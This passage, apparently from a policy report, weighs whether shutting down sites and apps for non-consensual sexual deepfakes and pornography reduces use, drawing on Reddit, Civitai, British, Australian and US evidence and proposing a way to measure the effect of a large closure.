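The pessimistic view is that closing one tool just makes room for another, which Ding and colleagues call whack-a-mole. In February 2018 Reddit banned a community of more than 90,000 subscribers who put celebrities' faces on pornographic performers. Many of them moved to a specialist site, which became a leading place to share these videos and get help making them. When that site closed in 2025, activity on other forums didn't fall. Civitai's models turned up on an archive the day after its rules changed, and one operator apparently ran hundreds of disposable apps. Medeiros and colleagues found that people now share files through temporary file-sharing services and private messages, and that many forum members know about the laws but aren't worried by them.

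The two views are partly compatible, because the first is about people and the second is mostly about tools. The whack-a-mole view explains why the number of sites, apps and files hardly ever falls, and why committed producers carry on. It fits less well with Britain, where total visits to pornography sites fell even though thousands of sites remained open. It also doesn't fit Australia very well. When three nudification services left the country, the one service known to have grown replaced at most 40% of their visits, although others may have replaced the rest.

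The obstacle view accounts for both of those falls, but it has trouble explaining the United States result. Getting a VPN is a nuisance and changing sites takes a few seconds, yet people kept up four-fifths of the time they had spent at restricted sites, either by using a VPN to reach a familiar site or by switching to another. These were ordinary adults rather than committed enthusiasts.

How much closing a site reduces casual use depends largely on whether casual users hear about its replacement. A site that reopens under a new name has lost its regulars' bookmarks and its place in the search results, so it needs YouTube videos, search engines or paid affiliates to win customers back. If these keep sending people to it, the whack-a-mole view will be right about casual users as well, but otherwise the tool may come back without most of its users. Closing sites should therefore reduce use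 more when search engines and social networks also stop sending visitors to the replacements, though no study has tested the combination.

A large enough closure would show which view is closer to the truth. If small obstacles deter most people, total use across all services should still be lower months later, but if tools reappear, total use should recover within weeks. Researchers would have to count monthly visits to both old and new sites, starting before the closure. The Institute's list of 181 sites would be a reasonable place to start.
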